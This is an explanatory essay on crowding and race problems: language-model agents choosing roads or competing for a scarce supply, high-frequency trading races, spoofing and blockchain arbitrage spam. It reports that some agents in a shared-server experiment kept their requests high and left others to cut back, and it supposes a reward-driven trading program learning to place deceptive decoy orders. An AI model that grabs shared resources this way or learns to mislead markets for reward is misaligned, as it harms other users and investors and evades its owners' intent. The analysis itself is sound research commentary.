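These results give a traffic service good reason to test its messages on whole populations of agents, since an answer that is plausible from one agent may be disastrous when 50 give it. The service would also need to repeat the tests whenever users change models, because the bare tip worked well with GPT-5.4-mini but produced a standing crowd with Luna.

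Even accurate travel times can lengthen trips when they are broadcast to every driver. For comparison, the researchers simulated simple programs that learn travel times from experience and usually choose the faster road. Their trips averaged 61 minutes without a broadcast and 91 minutes when all of them saw the previous day's times. The broadcast made the programs' estimates more alike, where previously each had its own.

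A service could also vary the message, recommending road A to 25 commuters and road B to the other 25. If everyone complied, all journeys would take 60 minutes, and nobody could save time by taking the other road. Ezaki and colleagues did not test this, so it is unclear whether agents would comply or try to outguess the recommendation.

Variety among the agents might also help, because copies of one model have trouble making different choices. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) rewarded pairs of players for giving different answers to open questions, such as naming any city. Two copies of a language model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for two people. Pairing different models reduced the overlap, and so did telling a model to list many answers and pick one at random.

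On the two roads, however, different models err in the same direction. If a third of the drivers used GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, a third Claude and a third Gemini, and each model responded to the warning as before, about 10% of drivers would take the named road. The average trip would still take at least 86 minutes, according to the travel-time formula. Nobody has run this experiment with a mixed population, in which the models might adapt to one another.

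The game is much simpler than real traffic. Its two roads are identical, and all drivers choose at once without seeing how busy each road is. Real drivers set off at different times, and an app that detects an empty road can send the next driver there. Crowding like that in the game would therefore be harder to sustain under live routing.

### Real navigation apps

Traffic that swings between roads is a more plausible danger. Bianchin and Pasqualetti (2020) showed mathematically in *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* that widespread use of routing apps can make drivers switch continually between highways. They propose regulating how quickly drivers react to congestion. Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023) modelled real-time recommendations in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* and found that they can leave part of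 the traffic queuing at its starting point, depending on how many drivers use an app.

Simulations with real maps suggest that navigation apps help most when only some drivers use them. In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) took routes from services such as Google Maps and TomTom and simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. When everyone followed one service, drivers travelled on up to 14% fewer stretches of road than when nobody did. In heavy traffic in Rome, most services cut carbon dioxide emissions when few drivers used them but raised emissions by up to 9.1% when everyone did. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19–22% when everyone used them. The simulations probably exaggerate the crowding because the routes reflected typical rather than live traffic, so the services could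 not divert drivers as a road filled up.

Cabannes (2022), in *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, concluded that apps had spread congestion through the network, which seems to contradict this. Both effects can occur, at different levels of use. In the Italian simulations, traffic spread over slightly more roads until somewhere between a quarter and half of drivers used a service, then became more concentrated.

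In Google's own simulation of Salt Lake City, Google Maps users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average (Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, 2021). That figure does not show how other drivers fared.

Google has since tried routing drivers for the benefit of the whole network. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in ten American cities. On alternate days, Google Maps steered drivers away from about 100 congested stretches of road in each city. Fewer than 2% of trips were rerouted. Speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted stretches and by 0.35% across all affected roads, including those that took the diverted traffic. The gains are small and Google was testing its own product, but they come from real traffic and, as with the warned minority, show that redirecting a few drivers can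 be enough to help. Google chose only detours with similar travel times, so drivers had little reason to object. An agent comparing routes for its owner might still refuse a detour that took even a minute longer.

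## Language-model agents that draw on a scarce supply

Some shared services fail once too many users arrive, whereas a crowded road slows down gradually. The economist W. Brian Arthur posed the El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe, in 1994. N agents decide separately whether to go to the bar, which is pleasant only if no more than C of them turn up. If they all expect a quiet evening, they all go and the bar is packed, but if they all expect a crowd, it stays empty. *AI-Farol* (2026) notes that the problem has no purely deductive solution, so agents have to learn.

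Recent experiments have replaced the bar-goers with language models. These agents often overload a supply more than agents that decide by coin toss would, but there is only weak evidence that more intelligent agents do more damage.

### Seven small models and five levels

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for a supply that could serve between one and six of them. The agents used small language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Johnson argues that cars or medical monitors might run models of this size when they lack a reliable internet connection.

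Each round, a model receives the number of requests in recent rounds, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicts the next digit. It gets no information about the capacity or the aim of the game. Outside code adds up the probabilities of the digits from 0 to C, which gives the forecast chance f that demand will fit. The agent then requests the resource with probability

p × f + (1 − p) × (1 − f),

where p measures how far the agent follows its forecast. If f is 30%, a pure follower (p = 1) makes a request 30% of the time and a pure anti-follower (p = 0) 70% of the time. An agent with p = 0.5 tosses a coin, whatever the forecast.

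An agent scores +1 if it makes a request and demand fits, or if it holds back and demand exceeds capacity. Otherwise it scores −1. Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Agents adjust p from experience | Agents form groups | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | No | No | Calculated |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No | Calculated |
| 3 | Different | No | No | 20 runs of 500 rounds |
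| 4 | Different | Yes | No | 20 runs of 500 rounds |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes | 20 runs of 500 rounds |

When the supply could serve fewer than about half the agents, level 1 overloaded it least often and level 2 most often. When it could serve four or more of the seven, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overloads almost disappeared when capacity was plentiful. The curves crossed near C/N = 0.5, and Johnson found a similar crossover with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use identical cheap software, but one with five stations should invest in diverse models that learn.

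### What the simplest agents already know

The level 1 agents do not use the forecasting procedure. Johnson gives each of them a request probability of exactly C/N, so their average demand equals capacity. The binomial formula shows that seven such agents overload the supply in 26% to 36% of rounds, depending on its capacity. The code for the other levels uses C to interpret forecasts but does not set the agents' average demand equal to capacity. Simple software would also need to know C/N to do as well as level 1, and the number of cars at a real charging site changes through the day.

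The levels also do not form a simple scale of intelligence. When supply was scarce, agents that learned did better with different models than with identical ones, and better still once they formed groups. But learning itself increased overload. Level 3, whose agents use different models but do not learn, came roughly midway between levels 1 and 5. Level 1 did best, but Johnson supplied its request probability.

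### When the score rewards overload

With capacity for one agent, the level 5 system was overloaded 91.5% of the time, while agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds. Demand fitted within capacity in only 8.5% of rounds, so these agents received the resource in at most that share and must have won at least 75.7% of rounds by holding back. Johnson describes the result as individual success amid collective failure, but an agent that won by holding back would still leave its owner's car uncharged.

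The scoring rule rewards such overloads. When the supply can serve only one agent, a single request produces one winner and six losers. Two requests overload the system but produce five winners, because the agents that held back score +1. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. If all seven agents requested with the same probability, a probability of about 40% would produce the most winners on average, and the supply would be overloaded in 84% of rounds. Learning well from this score may therefore lead agents to cause overloads.

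With capacity for five, agents produce more winners by filling the limit than by exceeding it, since five requests produce five winners and six produce only one. At a capacity of three, requests at the limit and one over it produce equal numbers of winners. The incentive to avoid overload therefore begins at a capacity of four, which is also where Johnson's sophisticated agents began to do best. The scoring rule may partly explain this crossover, and a rule that didn't reward holding back might move it.

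### Groups and the variance of demand

Johnson attributes the crossover to whether groups of agents fit within the capacity. At level 5, the agents usually split into three followers, three anti-followers and one agent on its own. If the two large groups take turns, demand is three or four, which always fits a capacity of four but always exceeds a capacity of two.

Johnson also uses variance, which measures how widely demand swings around its average. If each agent makes a request half the time, a group of n agents that always act together produces either 0 or n requests, with a variance of n²/4. The variances of independent groups add up, so seven agents split into independent groups of 3, 3 and 1 have a variance of (3² + 3² + 1²)/4 = 19/4. Seven agents acting together have a variance of 7²/4 = 49/4, and Johnson compares the numerators, 19 and 49.

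Larger swings do not always mean more frequent overloads, as the same example shows:

| How the seven agents act | Variance | Overload, capacity 2 | Overload, capacity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1.75 | 77% | 6% |
| In independent groups of 3, 3 and 1 | 4.75 | 75% | 25% |
| All together | 12.25 | 50% | 50% |

Average demand of 3.5 requests per round fits within a capacity of five, where overloads come from agents acting together. It exceeds a capacity of two, so large swings in demand leave some rounds quiet but make the overloads worse. The average excess over capacity rises from 1.6 requests per round when agents act independently to 2.5 when all seven act together. Under scarcity, variance therefore explains the severity of overloads better than their frequency, which Johnson measured.

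With 15 agents, adding groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when the supply could serve 40% of them and increased it by 8.9 points when it could serve 67%. Code outside the language models formed these groups by putting agents with similar values of p together. The starting values were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, with three above 0.5 and three below. Johnson reports similar results with random starting values, but leaves open whether agents on real devices would form groups without such code.

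### Large commercial models

The companion study *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) tests intelligence more directly. It covers 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds with three or four agents, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agent's prompt includes N, C and recent attendance, so ignorance of the capacity cannot explain bad choices. Many agents also receive a personality, such as "risk-averse" or "optimist".

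With four agents and capacity for two, the larger models overloaded the supply in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that made requests at random with probability C/N (capacity divided by the number of agents, here one half) would overload it in 31.25%. The scoring rule is the same as Johnson's, but here it favours staying within capacity, so these overloads are failures under the agents' own scoring.

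The evidence for a difference between large and small models is less convincing, because personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs, and the comparison has no confidence intervals. Personality alone could matter more than size. In runs with three large models and capacity for one, overload ranged from 25% when all were risk-averse to 89% when all were optimists. Johnson cites the comparison as support for his title, although Mori and Johnson warn that other differences may partly explain the result.

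They attribute the overloads to models that reason alike. If every pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of demand is

N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ],

where p is now the probability of a request. With four agents, a correlation of 0.3 almost doubles the variance. But an overload requires at least three requests, so overload in 72.5% of rounds implies an average of at least 2.2 requests per round, already above capacity. The optimists' choices were almost uncorrelated. These agents made too many requests, whether or not they made them together.

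Mori and Johnson also report figures that cannot all be correct if they come from the same runs. If overloads occurred in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must have taken part in one in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they assign 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent experiments with large models to a category whose members did so in only 20.6% of rounds on average.

The "tribes" in the paper's subtitle are three categories into which the researchers sorted 154 agents from separate runs, based on their behaviour. The agents could not communicate. In one category, about a quarter of the total, agents rarely made requests, and their longest spells without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. An operator that monitored only overloads would miss these agents. Groups did form in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), where 20 agents could talk to one another.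 According to Mori and Johnson, attendance in that study settled slightly above capacity.

### Seeing what the others did

More information about other agents can worsen outcomes, as it did for some of the road-choosing agents. Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, ran the bar game with ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. Agents that went to the bar each earned 10 if at most six attended and lost 2 otherwise, and those that stayed home earned 1. Every agent learned the previous round's attendance, and the researchers varied how many other agents' individual choices it could also see.

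Over 20 rounds, with later rounds counting slightly less, the group scored 192 when agents saw no individual choices and 125 when they saw everyone's. It would have scored about 821 if the same six agents had gone every round, and would have averaged about 510 if each of the ten agents had decided by coin toss. If every agent had stayed home every round, the group would have scored 128, slightly more than it did when agents saw everyone's choices.

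The prompt may have contributed, because it described going to the bar as usually the better choice. After pilot runs, the researchers chose this wording and the bar's capacity so that attendance would swing. They tested only one model, so the result is better grounds for caution about sharing individual choices than for a general estimate of the harm.

### Five services that share a server

Agents can also overload a supply by asking for too much at once. In an experiment on "competitive resource overreach", Huang and colleagues had five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power. The agents handled images, text, video, code and voice, and each could request between 2 and 8 units per round. If the total requested, S, exceeded 20, the server multiplied every request by (20/S)².

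Suppose each of the five agents requests 4 units and receives them. If one raises its request to 8, the total rises to 24 and the multiplier falls to about 0.69. That agent now receives 5.6 units, while the others receive 2.8 each. Whatever the others request, an agent receives the most by requesting 8, within the permitted range. If all five request 8, each receives 2. As in the taxi chase, this is the only equilibrium. It wastes half the server's capacity. The penalty doesn't deter the agents because most of the penalty for a larger request falls on the others.

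Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, each for five rounds with three repetitions. The first prioritized the agent's own task, the second prioritized avoiding the slowdown, and the third gave both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts led to less slowdown than the first, but none eliminated it, although the agents received a report on allocations and reductions after each round. Some agents refused to lower their requests and relied on others to do so. The researchers suggest hard limits or stronger coordination, which they did not test in this experiment.

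### Quotas, random access and more capacity

The remedies are easiest to compare for seven agents that each want one unit in every round. The table assumes that an overloaded supply serves nobody:

| Rule | Capacity | Rounds with overload | Units used per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 2 | 0% | 2 |
| Each makes a request with probability 2/7 | 2 | 32% | 0.9 |
| Each makes a request with probability 13% | 2 | 5% | 0.75 |
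| Each makes a request with probability 2/7 | 3 | 11% | 1.5 |

When overload is dangerous and agents cannot communicate, Mori and Johnson recommend that each agent seek access at random with probability C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. A language model could set the probability, and a simple random draw could make each decision. The method requires no central list of users, but it leaves much of the supply idle, and lowering the probability to make overloads rarer leaves even more of it idle.

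Self-interested agents would also have a reason to abandon random access. If the other six agents each make a request with probability 2/7, a seventh that makes one finds room 45% of the time, while holding back wins only 23% of the time under the El Farol score. Random access therefore works best if the provider controls it. A provider that collected all requests and drew two winners would have no overloads and no idle units.

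Quotas also prevent overload if the provider enforces them. With a limit of 4 units per agent on the shared server, each agent would get 4 units instead of 2. But equal quotas waste capacity if the text agent needs only 2 units while the video agent could use 6. An owner could also claim several quotas, or several lottery tickets, by registering copies of one agent, so quotas and lotteries may have to apply to owners instead of agents.

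A price would let agents with urgent needs outbid the rest. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) models a bar that adjusts its prices as agents learn when to attend. However, the bar aims for revenue as well as good use of its space, and the price that earns the most may leave seats empty.

Extra capacity requires no cooperation from the agents, but someone has to pay for it. In the table, a third unit reduces overload from 32% to 11% of rounds as long as agents do not make more requests. If each agent responds by raising its request probability to 3/7, the supply is overloaded in 35% of rounds, more often than before the expansion.

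## Trading firms that race for microseconds

On a stock exchange, the chance to trade at a posted price is also scarce. Most exchanges process orders one at a time in the order they arrive, a rule that dates from the days of human traders. This rule has led trading programs to race each other over a few millionths of a second, and investors get slightly worse prices as a result.

### Five firms and one stale quote

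Market makers are firms that post a quote, made up of a price at which they will buy a share and a slightly higher price at which they will sell it. The gap between the two prices, called the spread, pays the firm for being ready to trade. When public news changes the share's value, the quote is briefly out of date. The market maker races to cancel it while other firms race to trade at the old price. Trading against an outdated quote in this way is called sniping or latency arbitrage.

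Suppose a share is worth $100.00, and a market maker offers to buy one at $99.99 or sell one at $100.01. News then raises the value to $100.10. A rival that buys at $100.01 gains 9 cents, and the market maker loses 9 cents. If N equally fast firms, including the market maker, see the news at the same instant, the exchange receives one request to cancel and N − 1 orders to buy, and each is equally likely to arrive first. One of the rivals therefore beats the market maker with probability (N − 1)/N, which is 80% for five firms.

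The market maker has to recover these losses from ordinary investors. Suppose that in an hour 90 investors each pay it 1 cent to trade one share, and news moves the share's value by 10 cents ten times. With five firms, the market maker earns 90 cents from investors and loses 9 cents in each of eight races, which leaves 18 cents. Each of its four rivals wins two races and also makes 18 cents, so no firm would gain by changing roles.

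| Equally fast firms | Races the market maker loses | Each firm earns per hour | Investors pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 45 cents | 90 cents |
| 5 | 80% | 18 cents | 90 cents |
| 10 | 90% | 9 cents | 90 cents |

The spread is 2 cents in every row because sniping would pay better than quoting if it were narrower, and a rival would undercut it if it were wider. Adding competitors therefore only divides the 90 cents into smaller shares, without saving investors anything. If nobody could snipe, competition would push the spread in this example towards zero. A real market maker would still need some spread, partly because it sometimes trades with people who know more than it does.

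Faster machines don't end the race, because a firm wins by arriving before its rivals, however fast they all are. Suppose a faster connection costs 10 cents an hour. If only one of the five firms buys it, that firm wins all ten races and makes 90 − 10 = 80 cents instead of 18. Once all five have it, each is again equally likely to come first and makes only 18 − 10 = 8 cents on average. A firm that went back to the slower connection alone would lose every race. As in the taxi chase, the contest can use up nearly the whole prize, and the rest of the market gets only a price that adjusts microseconds sooner.

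This simplifies the model that Budish, Cramton and Shim tested against market data in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They looked at gaps between the price of S&P 500 futures in Chicago and the price of a New York fund that tracks the same index. A typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per contract from exploiting a gap hardly changed, so firms were spending more to compete for much the same prize. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

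### Counting races by their losers

Ordinary market data contain only the orders and cancellations that succeeded, so a race looks the same as a trade without rivals. For years this let the industry dismiss the problem as a myth. An exchange's message records also contain the failed attempts. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain these records from the London Stock Exchange for the shares of 350 large companies. They cover 43 trading days between August and October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages.

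Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, searched these messages for races, in which at least two participants tried to act on the same quote no more than 500 microseconds apart, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come that close together. In the most common kind of race, the winner was 5–10 microseconds ahead of the first loser. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange second won because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

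Races took up about 0.04 seconds of each share's trading day but accounted for 22% of its trading volume. Six firms won 82% of the races.

Market makers won fewer races than the formula predicts. An average race had about 3.3 participants, so a market maker as fast as its rivals should cancel in time in roughly 30% of races. Cancellations won only about 10%. One reason is that slower firms post many of the quotes. Participants outside the top six provided 58% of the volume that others took in races. Often nobody tried to cancel. In the example of the five firms, a slow market maker would lose all ten races, for a total loss of 90 cents. It earns the same amount from investors, so it could stay in business at the same spread.

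The average race was worth only about £2. Total race profits were 0.53 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) of the value of trading outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 trade. This was 17% of the spread that investors actually paid, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut this cost by the same proportion. They consider the cost of the races too small for households to worry about, but significant for large investors.

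The estimate is about £60 million a year for the whole UK stock market and about $5 billion a year for stock markets worldwide. The global estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. It is the weakest figure because it extends a relationship found in nine weeks of London data to exchanges with different rules and firms. It also covers only stocks, so it leaves out races in futures, bonds and currencies.

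More recent studies have lacked data on failed orders. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) examines why orders on the American futures exchange CME arrive within microseconds of one another. Races are the leading explanation, but the public data are not enough to confirm it. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) warns that public feeds show only the winners and so understate the amount of racing.

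*A Truckload of Satoshis* (2026), a newer study of cryptocurrency exchanges, measured the delay between the first and second steps of a type of arbitrage. For one version of this arbitrage on Binance, the delay that accounted for the largest share of trading fell from 70–80 milliseconds to less than 10. Profits per sequence of trades fell over the same period, unlike profits from the S&P 500 gaps. Competition may therefore reduce profits in some markets, although the study offers greater competition only as a hypothesis.

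### An auction every tenth of a second

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges stop serving orders one at a time. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and handles them together:

1. During the interval, traders send, change or cancel orders without seeing one another's.
2. When it ends, the exchange ranks the orders to buy from the highest price down and the orders to sell from the lowest price up.
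3. It finds the price at which the most shares can change hands, and everyone who trades gets that price.
4. It publishes the result and carries unfilled orders over to the next auction.

In the earlier example, a market maker was offering a share at $100.01 when news raised its value to $100.10. With auctions, the market maker usually has time to cancel the offer. A rival that is 5 microseconds faster gains from its lead only if the news arrives in a particular 5-microsecond window just before the auction, which happens about once in 20,000 times.

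Even if the market maker is too late, its rivals still have to outbid one another. A bid of $100.05 loses to one of $100.06, and so on, until the price approaches $100.10. The market maker then sells at about the share's new value and loses almost nothing. The firms compete on price, like the taxis that bid for a fare instead of racing to the passenger, so they have little reason to pay for a faster connection.

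The auction does not protect a market maker from a trader with private information, because nobody else knows enough to outbid that trader. Aquilina and colleagues therefore expect a saving of 17% but do not expect the spread to disappear. A simulation by Wah and Wellman, summarised in *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026), found that trades also become more efficient when the exchange brings many buyers and sellers together at once.

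One objection to these auctions is that they delay trades. With ten auctions a second, an order that arrives at a random moment waits 50 milliseconds on average. No human investor would notice, but a firm that trades the same share on several exchanges could see prices move elsewhere before its order goes through. Slower trading may also be unsuitable for some shares. According to *How Much Screening Buys a Second?*, Menkveld and Zoican found that a faster exchange widens spreads only when news is frequent compared with ordinary investors' orders. Otherwise, the ability to update quotes sooner matters more.

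Exchanges have a motive to keep the race going because they sell data feeds and space for traders' computers next to their own. In the example, an exchange could charge each of the five firms up to 18 cents an hour for a fast connection and collect the entire 90 cents. *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2024) models exchanges that compete hard on trading fees but profit from selling speed. In the model, the inefficient design can survive in equilibrium because an exchange that ended the race would lose income while much of the benefit went to investors.

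### Taiwan's move in the opposite direction

The closest thing to a large test of frequent auctions came in March 2020, when the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from holding one about every five seconds to continuous trading. According to the Taipei Times (2020), the exchange expected the change to make trading more efficient and give investors more information before they traded.

Two studies disagree about the result. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that adverse selection, meaning market makers' losses to traders who know more or react faster, increased substantially. Lower costs of other kinds partly offset this. An earlier draft reported worse results, with trading costs rising overall and traders posting fewer shares at visible prices.

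Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and found higher volume, narrower spreads and more stable prices after the switch. Citadel Securities is a high-speed market maker, so it has an interest in the result. It is also unclear whether the higher volume is a benefit. Indriawan and colleagues found the same increase but attributed it mainly to latency arbitrage, which made up more than a fifth of trading in London.

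Neither study settles whether markets should hold auctions ten times a second. Taiwan switched while the pandemic was disrupting markets worldwide, and Hong Kong is an imperfect guide to what would have happened in Taiwan without the switch. Taiwan's auctions were also five seconds apart, about fifty times the interval that Budish, Cramton and Shim suggest. A wait that long is a real disadvantage for people who want to trade, so ending it could help investors even if it also started a race for speed. The increase in adverse selection is the more useful finding because the theory specifically predicts it.

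### Speed bumps and false starts

A speed bump is a deliberate delay that an exchange adds to orders. If it delays everyone equally, firms arrive in the same sequence and the same one wins. IEX, an American exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds but can reprice certain orders itself in the meantime, so those orders are no longer stale when a sniper arrives. Other designs delay only the traders who want to accept a quote. In the example, such a delay would reduce the share of races the market maker loses from 80% to zero if it were long enough for the market maker to cancel.

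But it would also give the market maker time to back out of a trade with an ordinary investor. Polymarket, a site where people bet on events and prices, used to hold such orders for half a second but has quietly dropped the delay on its short-term bitcoin markets, according to Protos' *Polymarket ends trading loophole for bitcoin quants*. One trader described quoting prices under the old rule as "basically free money". If that is right, the delay, which was far longer than market makers need, protected them at other customers' expense. But the evidence is a few traders' comments, and nobody has published a comparison of spreads before and after the change.

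Chinese regulators have targeted the advantage traders get from placing servers close to an exchange. Exchanges there have ordered brokers to move clients' servers out of the exchanges' data centres, and futures exchanges have made preliminary plans to add two milliseconds to connections from outside, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *China clamps down on high-speed traders, removing servers*. Moving the servers removes the advantage their owners had over investors who never had a server there. The fast firms could then race for the nearest building outside, because adding the same delay to every outside connection doesn't change whose order arrives first.

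Races can also add load to the exchange's network. On the German derivatives exchange Eurex, some firms begin sending an order before they have finished reading the market data that would justify it. The first bytes reserve a place in the queue, and the firm can abandon the order a moment later. According to Eurex's *Insights into trading system dynamics*, firms sent messages purely to reserve priority, which created a high load on the system. In July 2020 the exchange set up a range of network addresses where firms could send such messages to be discarded. Failed attempts cause a similar problem on blockchains, which use different ordering rules.

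In a later dispute over the practice, the French trading firm Mosaic Finance claimed that market participants lost €75 million because Eurex let rivals flood its systems with corrupted messages. Eurex denies this, as Global Trading's *Eurex denies getting swamped by “corrupted” messages as HFT dispute escalates* reports. Eurex then announced that from April 2026 it would count messages on its network differently. Market participants quoted in Global Trading's *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* regard this as effectively a ban on the technique. Such rules address one method at a time and don't remove the reward for being fastest, so firms still have an incentive to look for another method.

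### Orders placed to be cancelled

Market makers cancel stale quotes to protect themselves. But a trader can also post an order without intending to trade, then cancel it after it has misled others. This practice, called spoofing, is the financial equivalent of the false shortage at the airport.

Many trading programs use the orders waiting on each side of the market to predict where a price is heading. Suppose buyers want 100 shares near the current price of $100.00 and sellers offer 100. A spoofer who wants to sell 100 shares at $100.03 adds orders to buy another 400. Buyers now appear to want five times as many shares as sellers are offering, and programs that treat this as demand raise their bids. The spoofer sells at $100.03 and cancels the orders for 400 shares before anyone can trade against them. The spoofer can then repeat the trick in the other direction to buy the shares back at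 a lower price.

The buyers overpaid by $3 in total. False signals also make honest ones less credible, as the taxi's false announcements did, so prices respond more slowly to real demand.

The United States banned spoofing in futures markets through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The intent requirement matters because honest firms also cancel orders all the time.

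Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted under the ban. The federal appeals court in Chicago set out the facts in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). For about ten weeks in 2011, he used two programs that placed a small order on one side of a market and large orders on the other. Once the small order had gone through, the programs cancelled the large ones and repeated the process with the sides swapped. A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

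Prosecutors had unusually good evidence of intent. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, once the small order was filled, or as soon as anyone began to trade against the large ones. On CME, about 36% of the small orders led to a trade, but only 0.08% of the large ones did. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. A jury convicted Coscia in 2015, and a judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction, distinguishing traders who cancel because something has changed from those who never wanted their orders filled.

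### When a learning program finds the tactic

A program that learns by trial and error could develop the same behaviour without anyone telling it to place decoys. Suppose the 400-share order earns an extra $3 each time, but once in a hundred attempts somebody trades against it, at a loss of $20. The average gain is $2.80 per attempt. A program rewarded for profit would come to favour the pattern, because its reward doesn't distinguish a misleading order from a well-timed one.

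In that case a court would have no specification or programmer's testimony, only a set of learned numbers and a trading record, and it would have to decide whose intent counts. The owner may not have known what the program was doing, at least at first. An owner who saw that almost none of the large orders led to trades, and left the program running, would be in a weaker position. But carelessness may not be enough for a conviction, because the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, said in its 2013 guidance on the ban that a violation requires more than recklessness.

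European law depends less on the trader's state of mind. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation treats orders as manipulation if they give, or are likely to give, misleading signals about supply, demand or price, unless the trader had legitimate reasons and followed accepted practice. A regulator can therefore start from the pattern of orders, but it still has to distinguish decoys from the large orders that a cautious market maker cancels when prices move.

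An exchange could avoid the question of intent by making every order stay in place for a minimum time. A spoofer would then risk having to trade. The honest market maker in the first example would face the same risk, since it could no longer cancel after the news and would lose all ten races instead of eight. Batch auctions might deter spoofers with less harm to honest market makers. If every displayed order had to remain for at least one auction, anyone willing could trade against a decoy, while competing bids would keep a market maker with a stale quote from selling far below the new value.

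## Arbitrage bots that fill blockchains with failed attempts

Many blockchains publicly record arbitrage attempts that lose a race to another trader, so anyone can count them, whereas ordinary stock market data omits orders that lose such races. The failed attempts also take up capacity that other customers could have used.

A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers. People use it to send digital money and to run small programs, such as exchanges that swap one token for another. New transactions join the ledger in batches called blocks. Every computer that keeps a full copy must execute every transaction, so the network limits how much work a block can contain. The unit of work is gas, and senders pay a fee for each unit.

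Fees on Ethereum, the best-known blockchain that runs programs, rise steeply when it is busy. Networks such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum charge less by executing transactions separately and posting compressed records to Ethereum. Each relies on a sequencer, a central system that puts transactions in order.

The order of transactions matters to arbitrage bots, which buy a token where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive. Suppose a token costs $100 on two exchanges on the same network, and a customer's large purchase raises its price on one of them to $101. The next bot in line can buy the token for about $100 on the other exchange and sell it for nearly $101. That bot's trades close the gap, so later bots can't profit from it.

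### Why the bots search blindly

On Ethereum itself, many pending transactions are public, so a bot can spot an opportunity, work out a trade on its own computer and bid in an auction for the right position in the block. The auction removes most losing bids before they reach the blockchain, as Wang, Saraf and colleagues explain in *Blockspace Under Pressure* (2026).

Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) explains why bots on the cheaper networks have to work differently. These networks hide pending transactions to stop anyone trading ahead of a customer. A bot therefore learns of a large purchase only after the block is published, when a rival has probably taken the profit. It also has no direct way to bid for the place just behind that purchase. But fees are low, and a transaction can contain a program that determines what to do when the transaction runs.

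An arbitrage bot sends a transaction that reads the prices on dozens of exchanges, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops. The bot sends these transactions continually because each one has a small chance of running just after a large purchase. Wang and colleagues call these transactions spam because they use shared capacity whether or not they find a profit.

As an example based on the assumptions in their model, suppose a purchase creates an opportunity worth 20 cents, each attempt costs 1 cent, and the order within the block is random. With n attempts, the purchase is equally likely to take any of n + 1 positions, and a bot profits unless the purchase comes last. Each attempt therefore earns an average of 20/(n + 1) cents before its fee. Bots keep adding attempts until there are 19, when average earnings equal the 1-cent fee.

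If the fee falls to a tenth of a cent, the bots will make 199 attempts. They will still spend almost 20 cents in total, so the lower fee only leads to more failed attempts, just as cheaper driving only led more taxis to join the chase.

### One success in 350 attempts

Flashbots examined a bot on Base that made 12 cents on one trade and paid 2 cents in fees. For each success, it sent about 350 transactions that found nothing. Together, those failures used about 132 million gas, while a simple arbitrage trade can use as little as 200,000. If the 12-cent trade was typical, the bot could break even only if each failure cost less than about 0.03 cents.

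Across a million blocks in February 2025, spam used about 56% of the gas on Base but paid 14% of the fees. It also accounted for 26% of the data that Base posted to Ethereum. In November 2024, Base processed 15 million gas per second, of which non-spam transactions used 12 million. Over the next four months, total throughput rose by 11 million gas per second, but the amount used by non-spam transactions stayed roughly constant.

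Flashbots grouped the bots by the addresses that collected their profits and found that two operators were responsible for over 80% of the spam. The bots had appeared to have many owners because they kept switching between different programs on the blockchain.

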